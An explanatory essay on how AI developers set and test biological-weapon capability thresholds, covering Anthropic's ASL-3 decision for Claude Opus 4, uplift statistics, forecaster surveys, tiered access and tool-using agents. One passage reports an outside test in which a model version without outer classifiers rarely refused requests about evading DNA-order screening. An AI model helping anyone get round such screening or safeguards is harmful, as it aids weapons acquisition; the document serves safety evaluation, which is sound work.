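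The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less fixed than they were. At the threshold for new kinds of weapon, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make models hard for even well-funded groups to jailbreak or steal. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, apply them to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it leaves Anthropic's commitment for this threshold weaker than the standard it thinks the industry needs.

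Both companies' thresholds also include chemical weapons, but their tests mostly cover biology. OpenAI uses its biology results as an indicator for the whole biological and chemical category because biological weapons could do more harm. That works for a threshold about general scientific assistance, but a model could improve at chemistry without improving at virology.

### Claude Opus 4 and the evidence for ASL-3

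Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes classifiers to block a narrow range of harmful content and tighter security against theft of the weights. The company had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but after testing it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Most of its tests could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it was above it.

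The table summarises the main evidence that Anthropic published in the model's system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests.

| Evidence | Unit measured | Result for Opus 4 | The company's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Procedure, written by a person with help | Average scores of 63 and 25 per cent, a 2.53-fold gain | Up to 2.8-fold acceptable; 5-fold a significant added risk |
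| Biosecurity experts questioned the model over three days | Skill in solving an adversary's problems | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remained | Experts' judgement |
| The model attempted two long virology tasks with tools | Procedure and design skill, in the model | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules danger out; above 0.8 suggests it is present |
| VCT | Corrections to a procedure | Above the experts' average | 22.1 per cent, the experts' average |
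| 33 questions about biological weapons | Facts about particular steps | Better than experts on 17 | 27 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Skill in reading figures and protocols and handling DNA sequences | Matched or beat people on three | All four |
| Designing DNA that works and evades screening by suppliers | Design skill, in the model | Did not complete the task | Complete it for at least one pathogen |

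A company that tested only factual knowledge would have seen no increase in danger with Opus 4. It beat the experts on 17 of the factual questions, and two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considers the marking unreliable, so the difference of one question is not meaningful. The increase appeared when people used the model or when it worked through a long task. In the planning trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had produced a 1.53-fold gain, compared with 2.53-fold for Opus 4.

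VCT contributed little, because Sonnet 3.7 had also outperformed the experts. The gain in the planning trial was slightly below the company's lower threshold, but with only 8 to 10 people in a group, it could have landed above it by chance. If the people without the model had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the gain would have been 2.86-fold, which is above the threshold.

The upper line could not have been reached, because it required a score of five times 25 per cent, or 125 per cent. Anthropic also lists a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If this means the difference between the groups' scores, it was also unreachable, since the group with the model would have needed 105 per cent.

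Markers gave partial credit for each plan, and all the participants made critical errors. The 63 per cent is therefore closer to the share of the planning that people got right than to the share of people whose plans would work. If markers had counted only workable plans, both groups would presumably have scored zero, with no uplift to report.

Anthropic acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It did not know how the relative importance of laboratory skill and theoretical knowledge should affect its estimate, or how uplift in a written trial translates into uplift in the real world. Its best estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it was being cautious because the model was close enough that the company couldn't rule out the risk, though it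 did not claim to know that the model was risky.

Epoch AI asked how Anthropic had reached its decision from evidence of this kind. The question is fair, but evidence too weak to show that a model is dangerous can't rule out the danger either, so the decision depends on which error a company would rather make. Unnecessary safeguards add computing costs and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards later if further tests showed they weren't needed. At the same time, it released Claude Sonnet 4, which produced a 1.70-fold gain in the planning trial, under the lower standard.

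Similarly, OpenAI now says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Ruling it out becomes harder as models score higher on the older tests, so new models are likely to stay above the first threshold. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models OpenAI released that November have a High rating for biological and chemical capability.

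### Five steps and a twofold limit

A gain such as 2.53-fold also depends on what the tester counts. Imagine a harmless task with five steps, all of which must succeed. A beginner succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time without a model and 70 per cent of the time with one. If the steps are independent,

gain at each step = 0.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17

chance of finishing without the model = 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8 per cent

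chance of finishing with the model = 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8 per cent

gain over the whole task = 0.7⁵ ÷ 0.6⁵ ≈ 2.16.

Suppose a regulator allows models to produce up to a twofold gain. With the same model and the same beginners, a tester who measures single steps would find a 1.17-fold gain and approve the model, while one who counts finished tasks would find a 2.16-fold gain and reject it.

Leaving out a step can also change whether the gain exceeds the limit. If the tester does the first step for everyone, four steps remain and the gain falls to 1.85-fold, which is within the limit. Active Site's trial left out steps by supplying the laboratory and materials.

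Ratios can also make small chances look alarming. If a model raised the chance of success at each of five steps from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance of completing all five would rise about 7.6-fold, but only from 0.03 to 0.24 per cent. Whether this increase matters depends mostly on how many people try. A regulator would need to set a limit on the final success rate as well as on the ratio.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent, partly because people differ in ability. Suppose half of the beginners succeed at each step 80 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, so the average is still 60. If the model raises everyone's success rate at each step by 10 percentage points, the share who finish rises from 16.9 to 31.1 per cent, a 1.84-fold gain, and the model is now within the limit. In the extreme case where the same people succeed at every step, the share who finish rises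 from 60 to 70 per cent, and the gain is 1.17-fold again.

One step can also affect another directly. In Active Site's trial, a model that sped up cell culture could have improved virus production results just by leaving more time for that step. In cloning, a wrong choice of materials made good bench work useless. Multiplying success rates from separate tests would miss both effects, which is a strong reason to have some people attempt a whole project.

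### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Even a carefully measured gain doesn't show how much more likely a disaster becomes. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked how likely it was that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent.

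Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results of Active Site's trial. This time, Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 per cent of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent without. Under that assumption, the median forecast was 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory corresponded to slightly more than a doubling of the forecast risk.

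The risk probably rises less than the success rate because the risk depends on more than a novice's laboratory skill. The survey's definition includes accidents at professional laboratories, which models may hardly affect. A deliberate attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get the materials. Forecasters may also have taken a fivefold gain as a sign that AI had advanced in other ways, so the extra 0.4 percentage points may not all come from better help for novices.

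The forecasters disagreed much more about the starting level than about this multiplier. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The answers moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, which could be because they were better informed or because they were reluctant to stand out.

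Expertise in the subject did not make people better at predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of people with models and 30 per cent of those without to finish, but fewer than 7 per cent of either group did. People with strong forecasting records came much closer, at 16 and 8 per cent, though the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. After learning the true result, 26 of the 65 people lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A developer could use such forecasts to choose between a twofold and a fivefold limit, but should treat them as informed opinion.

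### Limiting access and leaving the knowledge in place

If a threshold concerns help to particular people, a developer can respond by controlling who gets that help. For known weapons, Anthropic asks developers in its 2026 policy to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a model or stealing its weights. A developer could make that argument about a model that contains a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge.

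In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as generally available, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable and Mythos contain the same knowledge because the underlying model is the same, but they differ in who may use them and what the safeguards let through. Removable modules such as GRAM's would also vary access by user, but by switching off part of the network.

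Under ASL-3, Anthropic had already exempted vetted organisations from some of its classifiers while continuing to monitor their use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. Developers can also restrict access for particular users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

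SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, compared versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, but refusals varied with the safeguards. Versions with full production safeguards refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders throughout the testing. An early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused them, and did so less often than earlier models in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

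A developer needs to test both the bare model, to learn what it could do if its safeguards failed, and the finished product, to learn what an ordinary user can get from it. If the weights leak, the outer classifiers offer no protection, because a thief can run the model without them. In 2025, Anthropic judged theft a less likely route to widespread misuse by novices than a universal jailbreak, but theft matters more for a well-funded team that needs only one copy of the model.

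### When the model has tools

The first threshold compares people with and without a model, but an agent can search the web, run programs and possibly direct laboratory equipment, so its abilities depend on those tools as well as on its weights. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to a complete product, *ChatGPT agent*, which combined a model with a web browser, a terminal for running code, and access to outside data such as a user's files. OpenAI did this although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a weapon.

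OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same weights in a chat window with no tools could explain a flaw but not test an attack.

In biology, the automated route to Critical applies if a model *can* be connected to the necessary equipment, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by leaving the equipment out of its own product. This is sensible because customers can build their own tools after a model's release. For the same reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. But testers must decide which tools to assume, and a model that stays below the threshold with today's laboratory robots might reach it with next year's.

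The tests in recent system cards reflect this change. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three exploratory ones that go well beyond recalling facts:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised them.
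- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent a method for a prediction problem in computational biology. It scores the method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- A test by the company Sequitur Research has the model carry out laboratory work in simulation, by modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and designing checks on the results.

The first two measure skills that an expert might want help with, while the third has the model attempt the work itself. If a model could run a real laboratory, comparing novices with and without it would no longer make sense, because nobody would need to learn to use a pipette. The reliability of the machines would matter instead. A simulation can test whether the model gives the right instructions, but not how often a real robot would make errors such as spilling a sample.
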